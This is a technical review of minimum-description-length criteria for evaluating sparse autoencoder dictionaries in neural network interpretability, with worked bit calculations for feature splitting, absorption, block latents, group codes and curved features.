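Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the procedure on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs to reconstruct the images directly, with no other network involved. They used BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest values across a batch of inputs, so L0 can vary between images. They typically trained for over 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), stopping early if an SAE overfit. They set the tolerance at a mean squared error of 0.0150. Rounding to about 5 bits per nonzero value changed the error by about 0.0001, roughly as much as it already varied among the SAEs.

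At this fixed error, an SAE of intermediate width gave the shortest description. In narrow SAEs with a high L0, most of the bits encoded values, and the latents looked like small fragments of digits. In very wide SAEs with a low L0, the indices took many bits, and the latents looked like whole digits from the dataset. The latents of the MDL-SAE looked like longer pen strokes that several digits could share.

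This is the intuitive answer, and L0 alone would have favoured the near-copies of whole digits. But the only evidence that strokes are more interpretable is a sample of pictures, with no ratings from people or models. The dataset is also too small to ignore the bits needed to describe the decoder. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so a dictionary of 1,000 latents with 5-bit entries would add about 65 bits per image. Including these bits would further increase the description length of the wide SAEs relative to the narrow ones, and might move the minimum to a narrower SAE.

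### When splitting a feature saves bits

Wider SAEs often divide a latent of a narrower SAE into several more specific ones. This can be useful, as when a latent for mathematical terminology splits into latents for quantifiers and category theory, but it can also produce dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts. *Interpretability as Compression* takes both examples from earlier work at Anthropic and uses a toy model to show when splitting shortens the description.

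Suppose A and B are yes/no features, each present on 10% of inputs. An unsplit dictionary has one latent for each feature. A split dictionary has three latents that are never active together: "A only", "B only" and "both". The two dictionaries produce identical reconstructions.

If A and B are independent and each is present on 10% of inputs, both are present on 1% and each appears alone on 9%. The unsplit code takes 2 × H(0.1) = 0.938 bits. The split code takes 2 × H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 2 × 0.4365 + 0.0808 = 0.954 bits, so splitting makes the description longer even though it lowers L0.

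Now suppose A and B are strongly correlated, so both are present on 9% of inputs and each appears alone on only 1%. The unsplit code still takes 0.938 bits, because each feature is as common as before. The split code takes 2 × H(0.01) + H(0.09) = 0.598 bits.

| | L0, unsplit | L0, split | Bits, unsplit | Bits, split | Bits, latents encoded jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
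| Strongly correlated | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.938 | 0.598 | 0.595 |

The two codes have the same description length when A and B occur together on about 2.5% of inputs, a correlation of about 0.16. The split dictionary has a lower L0 if A and B ever occur together, so L0 can't be used to distinguish useful splits from wasteful ones.

The last column shows where the difference comes from. Both dictionaries encode the same four possible outcomes (neither feature, A only, B only or both), so a sender who encoded all the latents jointly would need the same number of bits with either one. Shannon showed that the joint entropy of two variables is at most the sum of their separate entropies, and equals it only if they are independent. Adding up separate entropies, as in step 4, therefore overstates the number of bits needed when latents are dependent. In the independent case, the split latents are slightly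 dependent because they are never active together, which adds 0.016 bits. The unsplit latents in the correlated case are much more dependent, and the excess is 0.343 bits. As a result, the procedure favours dictionaries whose latents are close to statistically independent.

### Paying for detail only when the parent is active

Some features imply others. All birds are animals, so an SAE could represent a bird with an "animal" latent and a "bird" latent. Training for sparsity instead favours one latent for birds and one for all other animals, because only one latent is then active at a time. This is called feature absorption. According to *Feature Hedging* (2025), it occurs when the SAE is wide enough to have a latent for each feature, and the decoder column of the more specific latent, here "bird", then contains both the animal and bird directions.

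Suppose animals appear on 10% of inputs and half of them are birds. The SAE with two exclusive latents has an L0 of 0.10 and a description length of 2 × H(0.05) = 0.573 bits.

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a tree instead. The sender first transmits whether there is an animal, which costs H(0.1) = 0.469 bits. Only if there is one does the sender add whether it is a bird. This costs 1 bit on 10% of inputs, or 0.1 bits on average, so the total is 0.569 bits. In general, with p_A for animals and p_B for birds,

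$$DL_{\text{tree}} = H(p_A) + p_A\,H(p_B/p_A)$$

The tree has a higher L0, p_A + p_B = 0.15, because birds activate both latents. (The paper gives p_A + p_{B|A}, which would be 0.60 here and seems to be a slip.)

Shannon required that if a choice is broken down into two successive choices, its entropy be the weighted sum of theirs. The tree's description length is therefore the joint entropy of the three outcomes, and no other code for them has a shorter average length. It is always shorter than the description length of the two exclusive latents, as Ayonrinde and colleagues say, but the difference is tiny for rare features. In this example it is 0.004 bits, less than 1%.

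The tree saves more bits if we keep the same "animal" and "bird" latents and change only how we encode them. Encoding them separately takes H(0.1) + H(0.05) = 0.755 bits, against 0.569 in the tree. So the main benefit of the tree is that the dictionary can have an "animal" latent that responds to all animals without using extra bits. The encoder and decoder need the same tree built in, because otherwise the sender and receiver would have to discover the dependencies first.

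A block latent is a particularly simple tree, since the sender transmits its coordinates only if the block is active. Ayonrinde and colleagues mention group-sparse autoencoders as an interesting case but don't calculate their description length.

### Independent additivity

A short code is useless for interpretability if nobody can read it. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement called independent additivity. If e(z) is the explanation of a code z, and z_i is the part of the code that belongs to latent i, then

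$$e\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big) \approx \sum_i e(z_i)$$

This property lets someone understand each latent separately and combine the results. Without it, they would have to study how latents interact, and 25,000 latents form about 312 million pairs. Linear decoders have the property for vectors, because the reconstruction is a sum of separate contributions. Trees also have it if we explain each tree as a unit. A powerful nonlinear decoder might allow a shorter code, but the effect of one latent could then depend on all the others, so Ayonrinde and colleagues exclude such decoders.

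However, meanings don't necessarily add just because vectors do. For verbal explanations, Ayonrinde and colleagues interpret the sum as putting words together, as in "big", "blue" and "ball". This works less well for "fake" and "gun", since a fake gun is not a gun.

Even among linear decoders, the shortest code may have latents that mix several concepts. In the correlated example above, the dictionary with the shorter code has a latent for "A and B together", whether or not people would recognise the pair as a concept. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) studies this problem in general, measuring L0 instead of bits. It shows that requiring each latent to represent a single concept can never improve the best combination of L0 and error, and often makes it worse.

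The first part follows from the definition, because adding a requirement can't lower a minimum. To find the size of the penalty, Mencattini and colleagues assume that concepts are perpendicular directions of length 1, each either present or absent, and that every latent is a plain sum of some of them. A latent for one concept then removes 1 from the squared error whenever it is active. If inputs contain four concepts and activate three such latents on average, the average remaining error is 1. A latent for two concepts that usually occur together can remove 2 from the error while adding only 1 to L0, so a dictionary gains more from mixing concepts that occur together more often.

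They also saw this in a small SAE with three latents, two active at a time, and four concepts, each present on 20% of inputs. The latents started nearly pure, and training rotated them into mixtures because this lowered the error. Real activations are less tidy than these models, but even an optimal SAE can have mixed latents when mixing lowers the error on its data.

### Rival codes with the same L0 and error

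A later argument for description length, from the end of October 2024, is that L0 and error often fail to single out one code for an activation, even with a fixed dictionary. Suppose f₁ and f₂ are perpendicular decoder columns of length 1, and a third column points along f₂ − 3f₁. Then

$$f_1 + f_2 \;=\; 4f_1 + (f_2 - 3f_1)$$

An activation at f₁ + f₂ has one code in which the first two latents both have the value 1, and another in which the first latent has the value 4 and the third has the value 3.16, once we scale the third column to length 1. Both codes have an L0 of 2 and no error, but someone reading the labels of the active latents would get a different explanation from each.

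Three latents in a public SAE for Google's Gemma 2 model roughly fit this pattern. Judging by their automatically generated labels, the same activation is about symbols under one code and partly about expressing inability under the other. However, the multiple of f₁ here is 0.01 instead of 3, so the second and third columns would be almost identical. The difference between their labels is therefore better evidence that the labels are unreliable than that there are two genuine decompositions.

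The bound L0(B + log₂ D) gives both codes the same length, but measured frequencies can distinguish them. Suppose that when the first latent is active, its value is near 1 a quarter of the time and near 4 once in 64 times. Encoding the value 1 then takes 2 bits, and encoding the value 4 takes 6. If the second and third latents take the same number of bits, the code with f₁ + f₂ is 4 bits shorter. An ℓ1 penalty would also be lower for that code, since its values sum to 2 and the other code's sum to 7.16, but it would add a third criterion to L0 and error, whereas description length replaces L0.

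This method is circular because the frequencies come from codes that some encoder has already chosen. If the encoder always used the first and third latents for such activations, the value 4 would be common and the ranking could reverse. Two codes can also have the same length. A shorter code is not necessarily closer to what the network computes. Grünwald describes the preference for short descriptions as a strategy for learning from data and does not claim that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true.

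*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* argues on theoretical grounds that different training runs of an SAE are likely to produce different dictionaries and codes. Description length can rank these dictionaries at a given error, but if two have nearly equal description lengths, it gives no reason to trust one's latents over the other's.

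## Extend the calculation to latents with several coordinates

Ayonrinde and colleagues encode each latent's value by rounding it and counting how often each rounded value occurs. This becomes impractical for a block latent, because three coordinates with 32 levels each have 32,768 possible combinations, and few latents are active often enough to fill a histogram of that size. Fel and colleagues therefore estimate the number of bits from variances.

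Suppose a dictionary has G latents with b decoder columns each, and k of them are active on an activation x. The description length at error level δ is

$$L_\delta(x) = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_\delta(z) + L_\delta(r) + \frac{1}{N}L(D)$$

The four terms are the bits for the support, the coordinates z, the residual r = x − x̂, and the dictionary D, whose bits are spread over N activations. The terms for z and r come from rate-distortion theory. The notation differs in the appendix with the full formulas, where k is the width of a block and ℓ is the number of active blocks.

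### How many bits a given error requires

The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest average number of bits that lets a receiver reconstruct a random quantity with a mean squared error of at most D. For a normally distributed number with variance σ², it is

$$R(D) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D} \quad\text{if } D<\sigma^2, \qquad R(D)=0 \quad\text{otherwise.}$$

With a variance of 16 and a permitted error of 1, this gives 2 bits. Each further bit cuts the error to a quarter. If the permitted error is at least as large as the variance, the sender can send nothing and the receiver can use the mean. The formula gives a lower limit, which codes approach by encoding many numbers together. Rounding each number separately takes about a quarter of a bit more per number. Among distributions with the same variance, the normal distribution needs the most bits.

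For several coordinates, we first rotate the axes so that the coordinates are uncorrelated. Their variances λ₁, …, λₙ are then the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The sender still has to decide how to divide the permitted error among the axes. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple but Accurate Approximation for Multivariate Gaussian Rate-Distortion Function*, give the exact solution:

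$$R(D)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tfrac12\log_2\frac{\lambda_i}{D_i},\qquad D_i=\min(L,\lambda_i),\qquad \sum_i D_i = D$$

Every axis gets the same error L, except that an axis with a variance below L takes no bits and has an error equal to its variance. This is called reverse water-filling, with L as the water level. *A Constructive Theory of Closed-Form Rate-Distortion Functions* (2026) notes that this is the optimal way to divide a fixed total error.

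For example, if three axes have variances of 4, 1 and 0.1 and the total permitted error is 0.6, the water level is 0.25, since 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.6. The axes then take 2, 1 and 0 bits. An even split would allow an error of 0.2 per axis. The third axis could use only half of its share, and the other two would take 3.32 bits in total instead of 3.

### The four terms in an example

We can compare a block dictionary of 4,096 latents of width 3, with 16 active, to a flat dictionary of 12,288 latents, with 48 active. Both store 12,288 decoder columns and describe each 768-dimensional activation with 48 coordinates.

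The support takes log₂ C(4,096, 16) = 148 bits for the block dictionary and log₂ C(12,288, 48) = 449 bits for the flat one. The average latent is active on one input in 256 in both dictionaries, but the flat dictionary has three times as many latents. Some papers count a full index for every active latent. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026), for example, counts 12 bits for each active latent in a dictionary of 4,096. That method would give 192 bits for the block dictionary, including 44 bits for the order of the active latents, which the decoder does not use.

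The coordinates take

$$L_\delta(z)=\sum_{g=1}^{G} p_g\sum_{j=1}^{b}\tfrac12\Big(\log_2\frac{\sigma_{gj}^2}{\delta}\Big)_+$$

Here p_g is the share of inputs on which latent g is active, and σ²_gj is the variance of its coordinates along its j-th principal axis, measured only on those inputs. The subscript + replaces negative values with zero. The error level δ has the same role as the water level L.

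Fel and colleagues set δ to a fraction of a reference variance that is the same for every dictionary. Their main results use 20%, which they chose based on how much error downstream tasks tolerate. They scale the activations so that the average squared entry is about 1, which makes δ about 0.2. Suppose each dictionary explains 80% of the variance and its 48 active coordinates share this equally, without overlap. Each coordinate then has a variance of 0.8 × 768 / 48 = 12.8 and takes ½ log₂(12.8/0.2) = 3 bits, so the total is 144 bits for either dictionary.

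The residual takes

$$L_\delta(r)=\sum_{a=1}^{d}\tfrac12\Big(\log_2\frac{\lambda_a}{\delta}\Big)_+$$

where d is the dimension of the activation and λ_a are the eigenvalues of the residual's covariance matrix. If the unexplained 20% is spread evenly, every eigenvalue is 0.2 and this term is zero. A dictionary that explained only 60% would have eigenvalues of 0.4 and would pay half a bit for each of the 768 directions, or 384 bits. The residual term makes it possible to compare dictionaries that reconstruct the activations with different accuracy. The procedure for flat SAEs has no such term and can only compare SAEs that all meet the tolerance.

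The dictionary takes

$$\frac1N L(D)=\frac{G\,b\,(d-b)}{2N}\log_2 N$$

A block's columns contain bd numbers, but b² of them only determine which axes the block uses inside its subspace, leaving b(d − b) to determine the subspace itself. Each of these takes ½ log₂ N bits, which corresponds to rounding in steps of 1/√N. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (Ramírez and Sapiro, 2011) uses the same precision for dictionaries of image patches. The usual justification is that N examples only determine a parameter to within about 1/√N, so further digits would be noise.

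For the block dictionary, this term is 94 bits per activation if N is one million and 1.2 bits if N is one hundred million. The flat dictionary's figures are almost the same because it has the same number of columns. A flat dictionary with 4,096 columns would take 31 bits per activation if N is one million. The term therefore matters when comparing dictionaries with equal numbers of latents on small datasets.

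### Bits per active latent

The bits per active latent are the total bits for the support and coordinates divided by the number of active latents. The table shows this value for the 3 bits per coordinate calculated above and for 8 bits, a common precision for stored values.

| | Block dictionary | Flat dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents | 16 | 48 |
| Support | 148 bits | 449 bits |
| Coordinates, at 3 bits each | 144 bits | 144 bits |
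| Support and coordinates | 292 bits | 593 bits |
| Bits per active latent | 18 | 12 |
| Coordinates, at 8 bits each | 384 bits | 384 bits |
| Support and coordinates | 532 bits | 833 bits |
| Bits per active latent | 33 | 17 |

The block dictionary needs fewer bits in total but more for each active latent. Specifying which latents are active takes about 9 bits per active latent in both dictionaries. At 8 bits per coordinate, describing the three coordinates of a block latent takes another 24 bits, while describing the single value of a flat latent takes another 8.

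A dictionary could lower its bits per active latent by dividing the same content among more latents, so a low value is not a sign of quality. The number is useful alongside L0, which can exaggerate differences in simplicity. At 8-bit precision, each active latent in the dictionary with an L0 of 16 carries about twice as much information as one in the dictionary with an L0 of 48, so the first dictionary is not three times simpler.

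Fel and colleagues call the support the largest term, which is true of the flat dictionary in this example at either precision. But for the block dictionary, the coordinates take about as many bits as the support at 3 bits per coordinate, and far more at 8.

### A Bayesian argument for counting active latents

Fel and colleagues also derive the active-latent count from a probability model. They assume that an activation is a sum of block contributions plus normally distributed noise with variance τ² in every direction. Each latent is inactive with probability 1 − π. If it is active, its coordinates are uniformly distributed over a b-dimensional ball of radius R and volume V_b. This is a spike-and-slab prior, where the spike is the probability mass at zero and the slab is the uniform density over the ball.

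To find the most probable code for x, we minimise its negative log probability, which has three parts:

1. The reconstruction error adds ‖x − x̂‖²/(2τ²).
2. Each inactive latent adds −ln(1 − π).
3. Each active latent adds −ln π + ln V_b, because the density inside the ball is 1/V_b.

Switching a latent on therefore adds ln((1 − π)V_b/π), wherever in the ball its coordinates are. After multiplying everything by τ² and dropping constants, the problem is to minimise

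$$\tfrac12\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda k,\qquad \lambda=\tau^2\ln\Big(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,V_b\Big)$$

where k is the number of active latents. Each one pays the fixed price λ, and its coordinates can then take any value in the ball without a further penalty. Other slabs give related penalties. For instance, a normal distribution adds a penalty on the squared norm of each active block.

The derivation shows that counting active blocks is right if the network's features fill b-dimensional balls. The comparison is meant to test whether they do, so the derivation doesn't show that blocks are better than single directions. With b = 1, the same derivation gives the ordinary L0 penalty of a flat dictionary.

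Another problem is that the penalty depends on the units of length, because it depends on a volume. With π = 1/256, R = 10 and b = 3, the ball has a volume of 4,189 and the penalty is 13.9τ². In units ten times smaller, R becomes 100 and the penalty becomes 20.8τ², although the network hasn't changed. In units 200 times larger than the original ones, R is 0.05 and the penalty is −2.0τ², so the objective would reward switching latents on.

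Fel and colleagues write that the penalty grows with b, since the volume scales as R^b, so a feature gets more dimensions only if they improve the reconstruction enough. But whether the penalty grows with b also depends on the units. With R = 1, the volume rises from 2 at b = 1 to 5.26 at b = 5 and then falls. With R = 0.5, it falls from b = 1 onward.

This happens because the spike is a probability and the slab is a probability per unit of volume. We can compare them only after multiplying the density by the volume of a cell. Ramírez and Sapiro describe this step for a single number. If we round a value x with density p(x) to steps of Δ, its probability is about p(x)Δ. They add that people usually drop the resulting −log Δ term because it doesn't affect which model is selected. Here it does, because the term appears once for every coordinate and b varies between dictionaries.

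With this term restored, the price in bits is

$$\log_2\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}+\log_2\frac{V_b}{\Delta^b}$$

V_b/Δ^b is the number of distinguishable positions in the ball, so it has no units. The penalty now rises with b as long as the ball is many steps wide and b is moderate. If the number of positions corresponds to 8 bits per coordinate, the penalty for a block of width 3 is 8 + 24 = 32 bits, which is nearly the 33 bits per active latent in the table. The corrected argument therefore approximately recovers the description length. It supports penalizing each active latent, but the penalty has to include the precision of the coordinates.

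### Charging for errors within the tolerance

The formulas above use the exact rate, which is zero for any variance below δ. In their calculations, Fel and colleagues replace it by a smooth version:

$$\tfrac12\log_2\Big(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta}\Big)$$

The two versions agree when σ² is much larger than δ. Fel and colleagues chose the smooth one to remove a discontinuity where a variance crosses δ, and found that it made the best block width steadier as δ changed. (The exact rate has a kink at that point but doesn't jump.)

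A good dictionary leaves residual variances close to δ or below it, where the smooth formula and the exact rate differ most. Huang, Yan and colleagues prove that the smooth formula can exceed the exact rate by up to half a bit per dimension, and that it stays positive even when the permitted error equals the whole variance. The example reaches this maximum because all 768 residual variances equal δ = 0.2. The exact residual term is zero and the smooth one is 384 bits, more than twice the number of bits needed to encode the block dictionary's support.

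If the formula added the same number of extra bits for both dictionaries, their ranking would not change. But it would add only 225 bits for a second dictionary with residual variances of 0.1, giving that dictionary a 159-bit advantage for accuracy beyond what the comparison required. At a fixed number of latents and active latents, wider blocks reconstruct better, so the smooth formula tends to favour them. This could have affected the finding that blocks of two to four columns give the shortest descriptions of DINOv3 activations. Recalculating those results with the exact rate would show by how much.

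Ramírez and Sapiro check that a description using the model is shorter than one without it. If all 768 entries have a variance of 1, sending them directly at an error of 0.2 takes 892 bits by the exact formula. The flat dictionary takes 593 bits, a third less. By the smooth formula, direct transmission takes 993 bits and the flat dictionary takes about 977, so the saving shrinks to about 16 bits. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, which reduces the bits needed for direct transmission and can also reduce the excess in the residual term.

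Huang, Yan and colleagues replace the 1 in the smooth formula with a smaller number, chosen so that the rate reaches zero at the right point. They wanted a function with simple derivatives for training networks. Evaluating a finished dictionary doesn't require derivatives, so the exact formula is better for that.

Fixing δ also doesn't fix the total error. Rounding adds at most δ per active coordinate to the error left in the residual. With 48 coordinates this can add 6% to a total of 768δ, and with 384, the largest number in the experiments by Fel and colleagues, it can add 50%. For a strict comparison, one would choose the water level for each dictionary so that all of them have the same total error. A dictionary with a small residual could then round its coordinates more coarsely, so its better reconstruction would legitimately save bits.

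### Curves, clusters and the scale of the coordinates

The coordinate term treats the points inside each latent as a normally distributed cloud, so it overstates the bits needed for points that lie on a curve. For example, on a circle with a squared radius of 128δ, each of the two coordinates has a variance of 64δ. The normal code therefore uses 3 bits for each, or 6 in total, with a squared error of 2δ. Sending the nearest of 15 evenly spaced points on the circle would use only 3.9 bits, with a slightly smaller error.

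Clusters have the same effect. If a block contains seven fixed points, one for each weekday, the sender never needs more than log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits, however small the permitted error. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) illustrates the general point with data from two subspaces. Encoding all the data as a single normal cloud wastes codewords on regions with no data, and separating the subspaces first lowers the rate.

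The normal code can also overestimate the description length of flat latents. A signed latent whose values cluster around +5 and −5 has a large variance, although one bit for the sign conveys most of the information. But several coordinates can contain more structure that the code doesn't use than a single value can. The normal code therefore probably overestimates the description length of block latents more, which works against the smooth formula's bias towards wider blocks. We don't know how large either effect is on real activations, so we can't assume that they cancel.

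The coordinates also have to be in the same units as δ. In the Grassmannian variant, the columns of each block are orthonormal, so an error in the coordinates produces an equal error in the activation. In the Vanilla variant, the squared lengths of a block's columns add up to at most 1, so wider blocks have shorter columns and need larger coordinates to make the same contribution. The estimator, as Fel and colleagues describe it, uses the variances of these coordinates directly. At high precision, each active latent therefore takes at least (b/2) log₂ b more bits than it would with orthonormal columns. For b = 3 this is 2.4 bits, or 38 bits for 16 active latents, and for b = 1 the minimum is zero. Calculating the variances from the contributions D_g z_g instead would remove the difference.

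### Earlier codes for groups

The idea of saving bits by selecting whole groups is older than SAEs. Huang, Zhang and Metaxas (2009), in *Learning with Structured Sparsity*, study regression problems in which only a few of p variables matter. They assign each possible set F of variables a code length cl(F), with the condition that the sum of 2^(−cl(F)) over all non-empty sets is at most 1. This guarantees that a code with these lengths exists. The complexity of a set is

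$$c(F)=|F|+\mathrm{cl}(F)$$

where |F| is the number of variables in the set and stands for the cost of their coefficients at a fixed precision.

For ordinary sparsity, the code for a set F of selected variables uses |F| log₂(2p) bits, where p is the total number of variables. If the variables come in m groups and F consists of g whole groups, the code needs only g log₂(2m) bits. In the example above, this gives 700 bits for 48 separate columns and 208 bits for 16 groups. Both figures exceed the exact counts of 449 and 148 bits because these codes also encode an order and use an extra bit per item, but groups save a similar proportion of bits either way.

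Huang, Zhang and Metaxas prove that signals with low complexity are easier to learn from limited data. Their result holds when the groups are known in advance and the signal follows them, but a block dictionary has to learn its groups from the activations. Huang et al. avoid calling their method "minimum description length" because their penalty differs from the standard one.

*Minimum Description Length Penalization for Group and Multi-Task Sparse Learning* (Dhillon, Foster and Ungar, 2011) deals with groups that are only partly used. In one problem, a feature can help to predict any of 20 related outcomes, and the sender has to specify which ones. The paper compares three codes. The independent code specifies each use separately, like a flat dictionary. The full code gives the feature a coefficient for all 20 outcomes, like a block latent. The partial code names the feature once and then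 lists the outcomes that use it. With 2,000 features and 2 bits per coefficient, the code lengths for one feature are as follows.

| Outcomes that use the feature | Independent code | Partial code | Full code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 13.0 bits | 18.4 bits | 51.0 bits |
| 5 of 20 | 64.8 bits | 39.8 bits | 51.0 bits |
| 20 of 20 | 259.3 bits | 59.7 bits | 51.0 bits |

By the same formulas, the full code is the shortest when about nine or more of the 20 outcomes use the feature. The partial code is never much longer than the shortest, which suggests that a flat dictionary could also benefit from groups if its code took them into account.

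Dhillon and colleagues propose a similar code for choosing features from known groups. Naming a new group takes 1 + log₂ K bits, where K is the number of groups. Naming a group already in use takes 1 + log₂ Q bits, where Q is the number of groups in use. With 4,096 groups, 16 of them in use, a new group takes 13 bits and one already in use takes 5.

### Which latents are active, and which are active together

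The support term in the four-term formula gives every set of k latents the same length regardless of how often each latent is active, although the coordinate term already uses these activation rates. The rates can be very uneven. *Latent Terms* (2026) finds that SAE latents in text-retrieval models form a Zipfian vocabulary, in which, as with words, a few are very common and most are rare.

Suppose the n-th most common latent is active with probability proportional to 1/n, capped at 1. Encoding each latent separately at its own rate then takes about 100 bits for the block dictionary and 295 for the flat one. If all latents were active at the same rate, it would take 151 and 453 bits. The block dictionary's code is still shorter, but its advantage falls from about 300 bits to 195. Huang, Zhang and Metaxas allow for unequal rates by giving shorter codewords to groups that are more likely to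 be active.

The support term also doesn't account for which latents are active together. Suppose the flat dictionary's 12,288 columns form 4,096 groups of three, and the 48 active columns always come from just 16 groups. The sender can specify the 16 groups, for 148 bits, and then which of the three columns in each are active, for at most 3 bits per group. The total is at most 196 bits instead of 449, so the flat dictionary's disadvantage shrinks from 301 bits to at most 48. The grouping takes no extra bits if the sender stores each group's columns next to each other in the dictionary.

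This only works if the columns are active in groups. If the 48 active columns came from 48 different groups, the same code would take about 517 bits, more than the ordinary flat code. Until someone measures how much a real SAE would save, the 301-bit difference comes partly from the dictionaries and partly from the codes that the formula allows them.

The reply to this objection relies on independent additivity, the requirement that people can understand each latent separately. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that if explanations add up in this way, the description length of a code should be the sum of the lengths for its latents. A code that saves bits by using groups of columns breaks this rule, because the receiver can't decode one column without knowing about its group. One could restore the rule by treating each group as a unit, as they do with trees, but then someone has to explain the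 groups, and the dictionary has become a structured one.

This is a good answer if description length is meant to measure how much a person has to understand. If it is meant to measure how much regularity a dictionary captures in the activations, there is no reason not to use a better code for the flat dictionary. A fair report can give both figures, 449 and 196 bits in this example, and identify which one supports its claim.

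A code can give each latent its own rate and still be a sum over latents, so independent additivity does not justify treating common and rare latents equally. Ayonrinde and colleagues already use such a code for flat SAEs.

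## Price curved latents and curves covered by many directions

A dictionary can cover a curve with many directions, span it with the coordinates of a block latent, or store the curve itself and encode a position along it. For a circle, each method uses one active latent. The block uses two active coordinates, and the other two methods use one. The number of bits depends on how much information about the curve is built into the code.

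### A circle coded to a fixed error

The comparison below is an unpublished calculation made for this report. The points are spread evenly over a circle of radius 1, and the receiver must recover each one to within a distance of 0.1.

If the flat dictionary uses one direction per point, each column covers the points up to 5.7 degrees on either side of it, because the sine of 5.7 degrees is 0.1. Covering the whole circle takes 32 columns. (With signed values 16 are enough, but the sign then takes one bit.) The active latent's value is always close to 1, so the sender can transmit only the index, which takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits.

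A curved latent transmits an angle instead. Rounding the angle to 32 evenly spaced values gives the same 32 points, so the angle also takes 5 bits.

A block latent transmits two coordinates. On a square grid, the cells can be at most 0.141 wide, since the error is largest at a cell's corner, half a diagonal from its centre. The square around the circle holds about 200 such cells, so the coordinates take log₂ 200 = 7.6 bits. Rounding up to a whole number of cells per side gives 15 × 15 = 225 cells, or 7.8 bits. But the circle passes through only 56 of them, so a code that covers only those cells needs at most 5.8 bits.

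Suppose a network has G circular features. A flat dictionary that tiles each circle with 32 directions has 32G columns, so picking one takes log₂(32G) = log₂ G + 5 bits. Picking one of G curved latents takes log₂ G bits and encoding its angle takes 5 more, for the same total. With 4,096 features, 16 of them active, both codes take 228 bits per activation. Clean tiling therefore makes almost no difference to the bits per token, although the flat dictionary has 32 times as many latents.

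The flat code becomes longer when a feature uses several directions at once. If three neighbouring tiles are active at every point, 48 of the 131,072 columns are active. Identifying those columns takes 613 bits instead of 228, and the sender still has to transmit their values.

Tiling also makes the stored dictionary larger. In 768 dimensions, 32 separate directions have 24,544 free parameters, while the plane containing the circle has 1,532. For a dataset of one million activations, the dictionary term of the four-term estimator is 1,002 bits per activation for 4,096 tiled circles and 63 bits for 4,096 planes. For 100 million activations, it falls to 13 bits and 1 bit. The sender could instead transmit each plane once, followed by 32 angles within it, but that already means treating the tiles as one latent.

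Dalili and Mahdavi point out that tiling may also require more training data, since the data must include examples for every tile. With 32 equally common tiles, it takes about 130 examples of the feature, on average, to activate each tile at least once. Two examples without noise are enough to determine the plane.

### When the strength varies

Many features also vary in strength, as the weekday circle in GPT-2 does. Suppose the radius ranges from 0.5 to 1 and the error limit stays at 0.1. The flat code now has to transmit the active latent's value as well as its index. Four levels of strength and 39 directions are enough, which gives 156 combinations, or 7.3 bits. A curved latent with an angle and a strength can use the same combinations, so it also takes 7.3 bits. The square grid still takes 7.6 bits, because it already covered every radius up to 1.

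| Code | Radius 1 | Radius 0.5 to 1 | Columns stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of many directions | 5 bits | 7.3 bits | 32 or 39 |
| Angle, plus strength if it varies | 5 bits | 7.3 bits | 2, plus the shape of the curve |
| Two coordinates on a square grid | 7.6 bits | 7.6 bits | 2 |
| Two coordinates, skipping empty cells | 5.8 bits | 7.4 bits | 2 |

The advantage of the angle over two plain coordinates falls from 2.6 bits to 0.3. The points now fill a two-dimensional area, so using their shape shortens the code only slightly.

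### Capture, shattering and dilution

A trained SAE may not tile a curve cleanly. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish capture, in which one small fixed set of latents represents the whole shape, from two kinds of tiling. In shattering, the tiles barely overlap, so a larger shape needs more latents. In dilution, several latents are active at each point and the set changes gradually along the shape, so the total number of latents is often about ten times the span dimension.

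To tell the regimes apart, Bhalla and colleagues fit an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets, to the pattern of active latents:

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

Here s_i is +1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not, and h_i accounts for how common the latent is. The coupling J_ij is positive if, given the other latents, i and j tend to be active together, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. The average sign of the couplings within a group indicates the regime. The last column of the table shows the circle calculation for each regime.

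| Regime | Latents in the group | Average sign | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About the span dimension | Near +1 | As many coordinates as a block, but an index for each |
| Shattering | Many more | Near −1 | About the same as a curved latent |
| Dilution | Many more | Near 0 | An index and a value for every overlapping latent |

Bhalla and colleagues measure capture with a restricted R²:

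1. Run the SAE on inputs that contain the shape.
2. Select n decoder columns one at a time, always taking the one that explains the most remaining variance in the shape's true contribution.
3. Set all other latents to zero, decode, and calculate how much of the true contribution's variance the result explains.

A value near 1 when n equals the span dimension indicates capture.

By this measure, SAEs captured synthetic shapes best with about four active latents. Bhalla and colleagues tested TopK SAEs with 3 to 25 active latents on 48 shapes: six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They rescaled the shapes to equal size, placed each in a random subspace, and added them together four at a time with almost no noise.

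Four of these shapes span 10.5 dimensions on average, so the peak at four active latents can't mean that those latents reproduce all the shapes exactly. The Ising couplings separated the shapes most clearly at about 8 to 16 active latents, which fits that number of dimensions better.

The test also had few latents with which to tile each shape cleanly, since 512 latents for 48 shapes is fewer than 11 each. Bhalla and colleagues also call the results below the peak "shattering", but unrelated shapes shared columns there, which is different from the efficient tiling in the circle example.

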